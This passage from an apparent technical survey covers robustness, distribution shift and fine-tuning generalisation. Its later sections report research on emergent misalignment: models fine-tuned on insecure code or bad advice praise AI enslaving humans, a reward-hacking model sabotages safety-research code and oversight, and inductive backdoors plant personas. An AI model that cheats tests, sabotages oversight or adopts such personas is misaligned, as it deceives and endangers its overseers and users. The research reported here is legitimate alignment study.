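$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Finding $\delta$ takes several extra gradient steps per image, so training costs several times as much. In a solvable case with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues worked out what this does to the features. The ordinary solution gives each direction a weight of its class average divided by its variance $\sigma^2$. Adversarial training keeps the averages but in effect replaces each variance with

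$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac1\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the permitted changes grow. Take a fragile direction with averages of $\pm 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a sturdier one with averages of $\pm 1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. The ordinary weights are 250 and 4. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$ they become 0.9 and 2.3, so the sturdier direction now has the larger weight.

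Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li gave a different account in *Feature Purification* (2020). They proved that when a two-layer network is trained in the ordinary way on sparse combinations of hidden features, each unit learns a large weight on one useful feature and a dense mixture of tiny weights on many others. As a rough illustration, suppose the features are perpendicular and a unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.03 on each of 10,000 others. An ordinary input with ten of the other features active, at strength 1 and with random signs, changes the unit's weighted sum by about 0.09. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 by 0.005, a perturbation of length 0.5, changes the sum by 1.5, which is more than the unit's own feature contributes.

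In their theorem, adversarial training removes most of the mixture but keeps the main feature, which is why they call it purification. They also proved that the network's neural tangent kernel can't resist attacks of the same size, so robustness on this task requires feature learning. The mechanism resembles interference, because many small contributions cancel on ordinary inputs and add up under attack. But the features in the illustration don't overlap, so a network can be vulnerable in this way without superposition.

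Large gains in robustness have come mainly from adversarial training, apart from the delayed robustness that some networks gain after very long training. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that adversarial training lowered a wide network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that the adversarially trained network got 45.8% right under attacks of up to 8/255. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% against stronger attacks of the same size, with about 94% on unaltered images, using far larger networks and a great deal of synthetic training data. On ImageNet in 2020, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, and the network scored 35.0% under changes of up to 4/255.

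Part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable if fragile features hold information that robust ones lack, as in the example where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 95%. In other cases, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution whose classes many classifiers can separate perfectly. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is accurate and robust.

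## What test accuracy predicts under natural distribution shift

Two networks with the same test accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy under adversarial attack. Test accuracy might be a better guide to performance under a natural distribution shift, such as a new camera or a different hospital, because nobody picks the inputs to fool a particular network. The two best-known studies of this seem to contradict each other. One found that networks with nearly identical test accuracy behave differently after a shift, and the other found that test accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift almost perfectly.

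### Same test accuracy, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways. To look for this, D’Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more data. They tested all 80 on strongly corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives each group's mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

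| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightened | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely helped predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

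Ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more in performance on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

This differs from the failures on Waterbirds, where the training data favour using the background in every run. In an underspecified problem, a reliable classifier would do as well as the others on the ordinary test, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. D'Amour and colleagues found that even which shortcut a model uses can depend on the random seed. Copies of BERT with similar test scores relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

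### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a line fitted against original test accuracy accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a reproduction of that dataset, and 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a reproduction of ImageNet. Larger shifts also gave lines, with an $R^2$ of 0.984 for satellite photographs taken years after the training images. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the regularisation moved CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it.

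The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the number $z$ such that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a linear classifier separates two classes whose scores are normally distributed, its probit is the distance from each class's average score to the boundary, divided by the standard deviation of that class's scores. If a shift halves this distance for every classifier and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, every probit halves.

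| Test accuracy | Probit | Probit after shift | Accuracy after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.5 | 93.3% |

These classifiers lie exactly on a line with slope 0.5, so $R^2$ is 1, but the second one makes seven times as many errors after the shift. Shifted accuracy can therefore be predictable even when it is low. Test accuracy alone gives only the ranking of the models. Predicting the size of the drop requires knowing the line, which normally takes labelled data from the shifted source.

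Miller and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions. Their shift rescales the class averages and the noise, and moves the averages in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained beforehand, so moving the averages hardly affects the scores. The deviation from the line shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

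### How both findings can be true

Part of the conflict comes from how widely the models' test accuracies vary. Suppose the test accuracies of a varied collection have a standard deviation of 10 points, and shifted accuracy follows test accuracy point for point, with random scatter of 0.5 points. $R^2$ is then $100/100.25$, or 0.998. If the collection is instead many copies of one model, whose test accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the same scatter gives an $R^2$ of $0.01/0.26$, or 0.04. The standard deviations of the BiT copies on ImageNet and ObjectNet were about this size. Test accuracy can therefore be an excellent guide for choosing between an old network and a much better one, but nearly useless for choosing between two seeds of the same model.

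Even when $R^2$ is high, the scatter can also be large enough to matter in practice. If the scatter were 2.4 points, as it is for ResNet-50 on pixelated images, the varied collection would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.95, but two copies of the same network could easily differ by three or four points.

How well test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift also depends on the type of shift. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the two. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test set scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so random seeds were not the only cause.

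Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, and so was strongest along the directions in which images vary most, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Ordinary noise is equally strong in all directions, so it swamps the ones in which images vary least. Two models with the same test accuracy can depend on those directions to different degrees, so their accuracy on the noisy images can differ.

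### Shifts that reverse the trend

A shift that reverses a shortcut changes something that many models use, so it does not act in a random direction. In a simple example, a core feature and a shortcut are independent given the label, and each has class averages of $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier adds the core feature to $b$ times the shortcut.

| Weight $b$ on the shortcut | Test accuracy | Both features half as strong | Shortcut reversed |
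|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier with the best test accuracy stays the best when both features weaken but becomes the worst when the shortcut reverses. The classifiers are the same in both cases, so a linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under the first shift doesn't show that they avoid the shortcut.

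Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make this objection to the benchmarks themselves. Domain generalisation is the study of models that must work on data from a source they were not trained on, and ordinary training often does best on its benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and showed that the upward trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had the trend. A network that expects cows on grass and camels on sand, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, can do well on a new test set if most of the cows in that set still stand on grass.

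The argument undermines the common inference that shortcuts must rarely do harm because better test accuracy usually brings better accuracy under shift. It doesn't establish how often harmful shifts happen in real use, and a benchmark with a clear trend is still a fair test of the particular shift it contains. For testing shortcuts, the paper recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in the data.

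Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also rise while accuracy on part of it falls. If better models gain 30 points on half of the set and lose 10 on the other half, their overall accuracy still rises by 10 points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they used thousands of trained models and searched for shifted examples that the most accurate models got wrong. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models with higher test accuracy tended to do worse.

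A search for reversals will tend to find some by chance. Mislabelled images would also produce reversals, because a better model's predictions match wrong labels less often. The subsets were semantically coherent, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise in training can also reverse the trend when combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. The earlier regression with 10,000 weak features suggests how this can happen. The noise stored in their weights largely cancelled out on new inputs, but if a shift moves many of these features together in a direction that matches the weights, their contributions can add up instead.

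### Effective robustness and CLIP

If better test accuracy already brings better shifted accuracy, a method that claims to improve robustness should do more than move a model along the line. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness in 2020 to measure this. It is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the trend predicts from its ordinary test accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f)\big)$$

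where $\beta$ is the trend fitted to ordinarily trained models. A positive value is not always desirable. Take the two-class example in which a classifier scored 97.7% and then 84.1%, and let it guess at random on half of the inputs. Its accuracies fall to 73.9% and 67.1%. The trend predicts 62.6%, so its effective robustness is 4.5 points, although it is worse on both tests.

CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, was far above the trend without such tricks. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that it matched a ResNet-101's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each image with written class names. It scored 60.2% on sketches of the same classes, against 25.2% for the ResNet-101, and 72.3% on ObjectNet, against 32.6%.

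CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its use of language and its training objective. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested the effects of these differences separately. They recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet images, then trained some models on the images and captions using CLIP's method, and others on the same images with ordinary labels. The models trained on captions were no more robust than those trained on labels. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause of its greater robustness, and that language, the objective and the size of the dataset contributed little.

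Some of CLIP's advantage may come from having trained on images similar to the "shifted" ones. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered a large web dataset down to natural photographs. CLIP models trained on these did much worse on drawings and other renditions. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues found that the effective robustness of CLIP models shrinks when the trend also accounts for their accuracy on data like their training data.

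CLIP models have shortcuts of their own. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Qizhou Wang and colleagues grouped photographs of animals by background. Many CLIP models lost accuracy on the less usual backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers lost much less. The researchers had chosen backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, so the comparison favours the ImageNet classifiers, but CLIP models with other architectures and training data had the same weakness.

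### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Pretrained models are not always above the trend after fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images followed the same trend as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different trend.

Ananya Kumar and colleagues offered an explanation for such losses in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Fine-tuning for a new task usually starts with a new output layer that has random weights. Those weights cause the layer's early errors, but gradient descent corrects the errors partly by changing the pretrained features in the layers below.

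A model with three weights shows the damage. Let the feature be $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ and the output $vh$. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so $h$ already equals the correct output and the model only has to learn $v = 1$. The fine-tuning data contain a single example, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, with label 1.

If $v$ starts at 3, the output is 3 and the error is 2. Gradient descent lowers both $v$ and $b_1$, although $b_1$ was already right. With small steps, it keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant and stops at $v = 2.85$ and $b_1 = 0.35$, whose product is 1. The network now gets the training example right, but $b_2$ is still 1 because $x_2$ was always zero in training. An input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ therefore gets an output of 2.85 instead of 1, because the output layer has adapted only to the part of the representation that changed.

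The remedy is called linear probing then fine-tuning. Engineers first freeze the pretrained network and train only the output layer. They then train all the weights, with the trained output layer as the starting point. In the example, the first step sets $v$ to 1, which brings the error to zero. The second step therefore changes nothing, and both inputs get the right answer.

Kumar and his co-authors compared the methods on ten shifted datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing on ordinary test data but 7 points less accurate after the shift. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on ordinary data and by 10 after the shift. Fine-tuning did worse than probing mainly when the shift was large and the pretrained features were good enough to be worth preserving.

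Later work supports the procedure but complicates the explanation. In a 2024 analysis that included language models, Akiyoshi Tomihari and Issei Sato found that linear probing also makes the output weights much larger. With larger output weights, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output. The benefit therefore comes partly from the size of the new layer's weights as well as from the layer's accuracy. The larger weights can also make the model's confidence less reliable.

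Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness when the output layer doesn't start out random. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with an output layer built from the written class names, which worked well from the start, but the model still lost robustness. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered much of the loss.

### Predicting failure from inside the network

Test accuracy can't identify which of two equally accurate networks will fail under shift, so researchers have looked for better predictors. One is agreement, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when networks' accuracies on the original and shifted data lie on a line, their agreement rates tend to lie on a very similar line. Because measuring agreement requires only the networks' predictions, researchers can fit this line without labels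 from the shifted data and use it to estimate accuracy there. The method is least reliable when accuracies don't lie on a line, which is also when an estimate would be most useful.

Two proposals from 2026 use the network's internal computations instead. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, calculated how much each channel of a convolutional network contributes to the score of an image's correct class. They compared this list $p(x)$ with the average list $\bar p$ for training images of that class:

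$$\text{DPS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(p(x),\,\bar p\,\big)$$

Across several networks and datasets, the correlation between this shift and the increase in loss was at least 0.78 for individual images. The shift also grew as corruptions of CIFAR-10 images became more damaging.

Some of the correlation is to be expected, because the contributions add up to approximately the correct class's score and the loss depends directly on that score. The measure can also miss a failure. If the contributions fall from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.1, the score drops by 90% but the cosine doesn't change.

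The larger problem for forecasting is that the formula needs each image's true label, and anyone who has the labels can measure accuracy directly. Using the predicted label instead would be risky when the network relies on shortcuts. If it classifies a cow on sand as a camel because of the sand, the contributions may look typical of a camel. The measure is better suited to identifying, after a failure, which channels went wrong. Even then it depends on clean training labels, since 20% label noise lowered one correlation from 0.93 to 0.86.

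Khaitan and Banerjee applied their measure of class separation, which is how far classes differ in their patterns of weighted connections, to shifted data. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions, the average separation fell from 0.365 to 0.064 for Inception V3 and from 0.227 to 0.078 for ResNet-50. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so part of the change may come from which classes it includes. Inception V3 had the higher separation on ordinary images but the lower on ImageNet-R, so separation on ordinary images did not predict separation after the shift.

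A related measure, the distance between ordinary and shifted data, was not very sensitive. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, were only slightly further from the original data than a careful reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set. Khaitan and Banerjee therefore present their statistics as a way to diagnose the representation, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. An internal measure could forecast failures only if it worked without labels and predicted which of several networks with equal test accuracy would do worse after a shift.

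## How fine-tuned language models generalise from pretrained features

A language model gets most of its features from pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, often a few thousand examples. How the model behaves outside that dataset depends largely on which existing features fine-tuning strengthens.

### Small changes to a pretrained model

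If fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features, the lazy regime should describe it well, with training starting from the pretrained weights rather than random ones. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with regression on the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel in 14 language tasks. The two often agreed when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word, such as the last word of "It was ..." after a film review. Such a prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights need to change only slightly. But the kernel described fine-tuning poorly in some tasks.

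In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights and derived a limit on how far the model can depart from its linear approximation. They tested this on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

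In classifying reviews as positive or negative, the strongest penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.29, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 89.3%. The gap between the model's outputs and those of the linear version shrank much less, from 2.79 to 1.71, and weaker penalties sometimes widened it. The linear description is therefore only rough, even when the weights barely move.

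In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues looked more directly for reuse of pretrained abilities, using small models trained on artificial tasks whose required abilities were known. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed when the model used an ability, and rarely removed the ability itself. A little further training brought back abilities that had seemed lost.

### Pretraining as a bias on fine-tuning

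Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, solved a model of both pretraining and fine-tuning. Each input $i$ has an effective weight $\beta_i$, the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight, and a second pair of weights allows $\beta_i$ to be negative. The model closely resembles the earlier one that wrote each weight as a difference of squares. Fine-tuning on the new task starts from the pretrained first-layer weights, with the output weights reset to a fixed value.

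Fine-tuning reaches the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the new data. The penalty can depend on $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$, the weight that input $i$ had after pretraining.

| What fine-tuning does | Cost it minimises | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses features almost unchanged | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/\lvert\beta_i^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Those that use all the pretrained inputs |
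| Learns a few features afresh | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Those that use a few new inputs |
| Ignores pretraining and spreads the weights | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ | Those where neither reuse nor sparsity would help |
| Reuses features and refines them | Between the first two | Those that use a few of the pretrained inputs |

Suppose two inputs and the label all equal 1 in every fine-tuning example, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. If the pretrained weights were 1 and 0.1, minimising the first cost gives new weights of 0.91 and 0.09, whereas minimising the plain sum of squares gives 0.5 each. The two inputs are identical in the fine-tuning data, so the first input's larger weight comes entirely from pretraining.

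The starting weights determine which penalty applies. If the weights are large at the start of pretraining, or the output weights are large at the start of fine-tuning, fine-tuning does not reuse the pretrained features. If the first layer starts small relative to the output layer, its features stay small during pretraining and can still change during fine-tuning. The penalty grows as a power of $\beta_i$, with an exponent between 1 (full sparsity) and 2, and falls as a power of $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$, with an exponent between 0 and 1 (full reuse). Anguita and colleagues prove that the first exponent always exceeds the second by at least 1, so no choice of starting weights gives both full reuse and full sparsity.

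Researchers tested the theory by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 98 of CIFAR-100's classes and fine-tuning it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers' starting weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the starting weights reduced it, as predicted. The amount of shrinking did not have a consistent effect, and the researchers did not control how many features the tasks shared. They also tested transformers on modular addition, but they did not test language models, so applying the theory to language models is an extrapolation.

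### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Pretraining can make a network prefer one feature over another when the training data do not separate them. Training from scratch can do this too, and an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how such preferences can affect a system that acts. In the game, an agent (a network that chooses moves) must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

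When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent under a distribution shift but pursues an unintended goal. If the agent had fallen into an unfamiliar kind of pit, that would have been a capability failure instead. Reward falls in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the agent still does well, for example by measuring how often it reaches the end of the level without the coin.

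"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network represents a goal internally. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as a few exceptions help an image classifier learn a core feature.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice.

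The journal version appeared in Nature in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the choice of questions.

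*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that emergent misalignment did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational. The educational version contained much the same insecure code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. The two versions differed in what the answers implied about the assistant that wrote them. Emergent misalignment also differs from a simple loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests, and it complied far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

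Misalignment can also occur without much loss of capability. In experiments by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues in 2025, some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. Like the CoinRun agent, these models kept their skills but used them differently.

### Persona features

Fine-tuning a language model on flawed code can also change its views on unrelated subjects, such as ruling the world. To explain this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character's features lowers the training loss by making flawed answers more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more probable.

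The OpenAI team first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers never did. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not just the loss of safety training.

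They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from pretraining text. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose the most on 44 test questions. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

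The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misaligned answers. The feature's activity increased more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

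Steering shows that these features can change the behaviour, but they were selected for that ability. The evidence that fine-tuning works through them comes from the consistent rise in their activity across separately trained models and from the effect of subtracting them. A model trained with reinforcement learning provides further support. It received only a single score for each answer, with higher scores for bad advice, and also became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model probably used a representation it already had.

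The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. Different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked at features whose activity fell after fine-tuning. The feature that fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's answers. Restoring it kept both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Subtracting features of this kind from the original model usually caused little misalignment, so they seem to protect against misalignment while the toxic persona drives it.

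Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Steering produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features originate in pretraining, although a search can't show what the models would have learned without those stories.

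### Why the general solution wins

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit that data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why fine-tuning produces general misalignment instead. They had already found that separately fine-tuned models share a direction for general misalignment, and that removing the direction found in one model suppressed misalignment in others.

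They could train the narrow solution only by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a given size of weight change, which makes it easier for gradient descent to learn. It was also more stable, since small random changes to the weights raised its loss less. Its direction had more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important.

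This fits Anguita and colleagues' theory if general misalignment acts like the input with a pretrained weight of 1 and "bad advice about medicine only" like the one with 0.1. Most of the change during fine-tuning would then go to the general feature, which is also active on other subjects. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured such weights in a language model.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that models with similar directions may not compute the behaviour with the same components, since two models could write to the same direction from different attention heads.

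### Old bird names and learned cheating

If the explanation is right, fine-tuning on narrow data should also bring out characters that are not malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for about 200 bird species. It then often answered questions on unrelated topics as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on his persona, although no single fact identified him.

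The bird data could come from the nineteenth century or from a modern writer who uses old names only for birds. If both explanations make every training answer equally probable, no number of examples can change the odds between them. The model's preference for the first explanation must then come from the pretraining data, which contains many old books and few such writers.

These datasets were designed to produce odd results, but Anthropic studied a more natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When asked to work on code for safety research, it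 tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Later safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks.

Cheating on coding problems had a weaker effect in Wang and colleagues' earlier study than in Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues' model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main misalignment test. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the weaker effect. Anthropic's researchers had also made it easier than normal for their model to discover how to cheat.

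### How reliably the effect appears

Attempts to replicate the original 20% rate of misalignment on open-weight models have given mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 models, mainly the largest. It also cites a 2025 study by Dickson that found rates well below 1%, though these were still about ten times the models' rates before fine-tuning.

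*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. Susceptibility to misalignment varied widely and had no clear relationship to model size. Deception rose fairly consistently, but models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. Coherence fell in every model and capability fell in some, so part of what looks like misalignment may be general damage. The overall rate also depends on the judge, the threshold for calling an answer misaligned and the choice of questions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

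Surface features of the training data also affect how fine-tuned models generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment induced in open-weight models. Most of this rapid recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. With the lengths equalised, the models could become misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal signature. Wang and colleagues had brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. The open-weight result is a reason to check whether style contributed to that recovery.

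The feature account could explain these differences if some models represent malicious characters more strongly than others. But this is only an explanation after the fact unless researchers can use it to predict from the pretrained models which ones are susceptible. None of these replications covers the leading closed models of 2026.

### How far the comparison with image shortcuts goes

Language models can also learn ordinary shortcuts in post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches them to follow instructions and give good answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on artificial tasks in which spurious correlations affected 10% or 90% of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO)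 uses pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad.

Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%. The preference-based methods held up relatively well in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with long, complex contexts, such as answering questions about a document. No method was always best, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that learning from preferences generally prevents shortcuts.

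These tasks and CoinRun are similar to Waterbirds. In each, the training data support more than one rule, and the rule the system learns fails once a correlation changes. Emergent misalignment involves the same ambiguity and preference for features that are easy to use. But the question about ruling the world contains no code, so the model's answer isn't caused by a misleading cue in the input. Instead, fine-tuning has changed the kind of answer the model tends to give. An image shortcut is usually a poor rule for the task itself, whereas the insecure-code model does its training task as intended but generalises what it learned too widely. The loss also doesn't specify how the model should answer unrelated questions, though people expect those answers to stay the same.

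Counterexamples may also correct a fine-tuned language model less than they correct an image classifier. A picture of a landbird over water directly contradicts a classifier that relies on the background. Good advice contradicts a bad persona less, because a language model assigns probabilities to answers and can fit a mixed dataset by making bad answers only somewhat probable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure.

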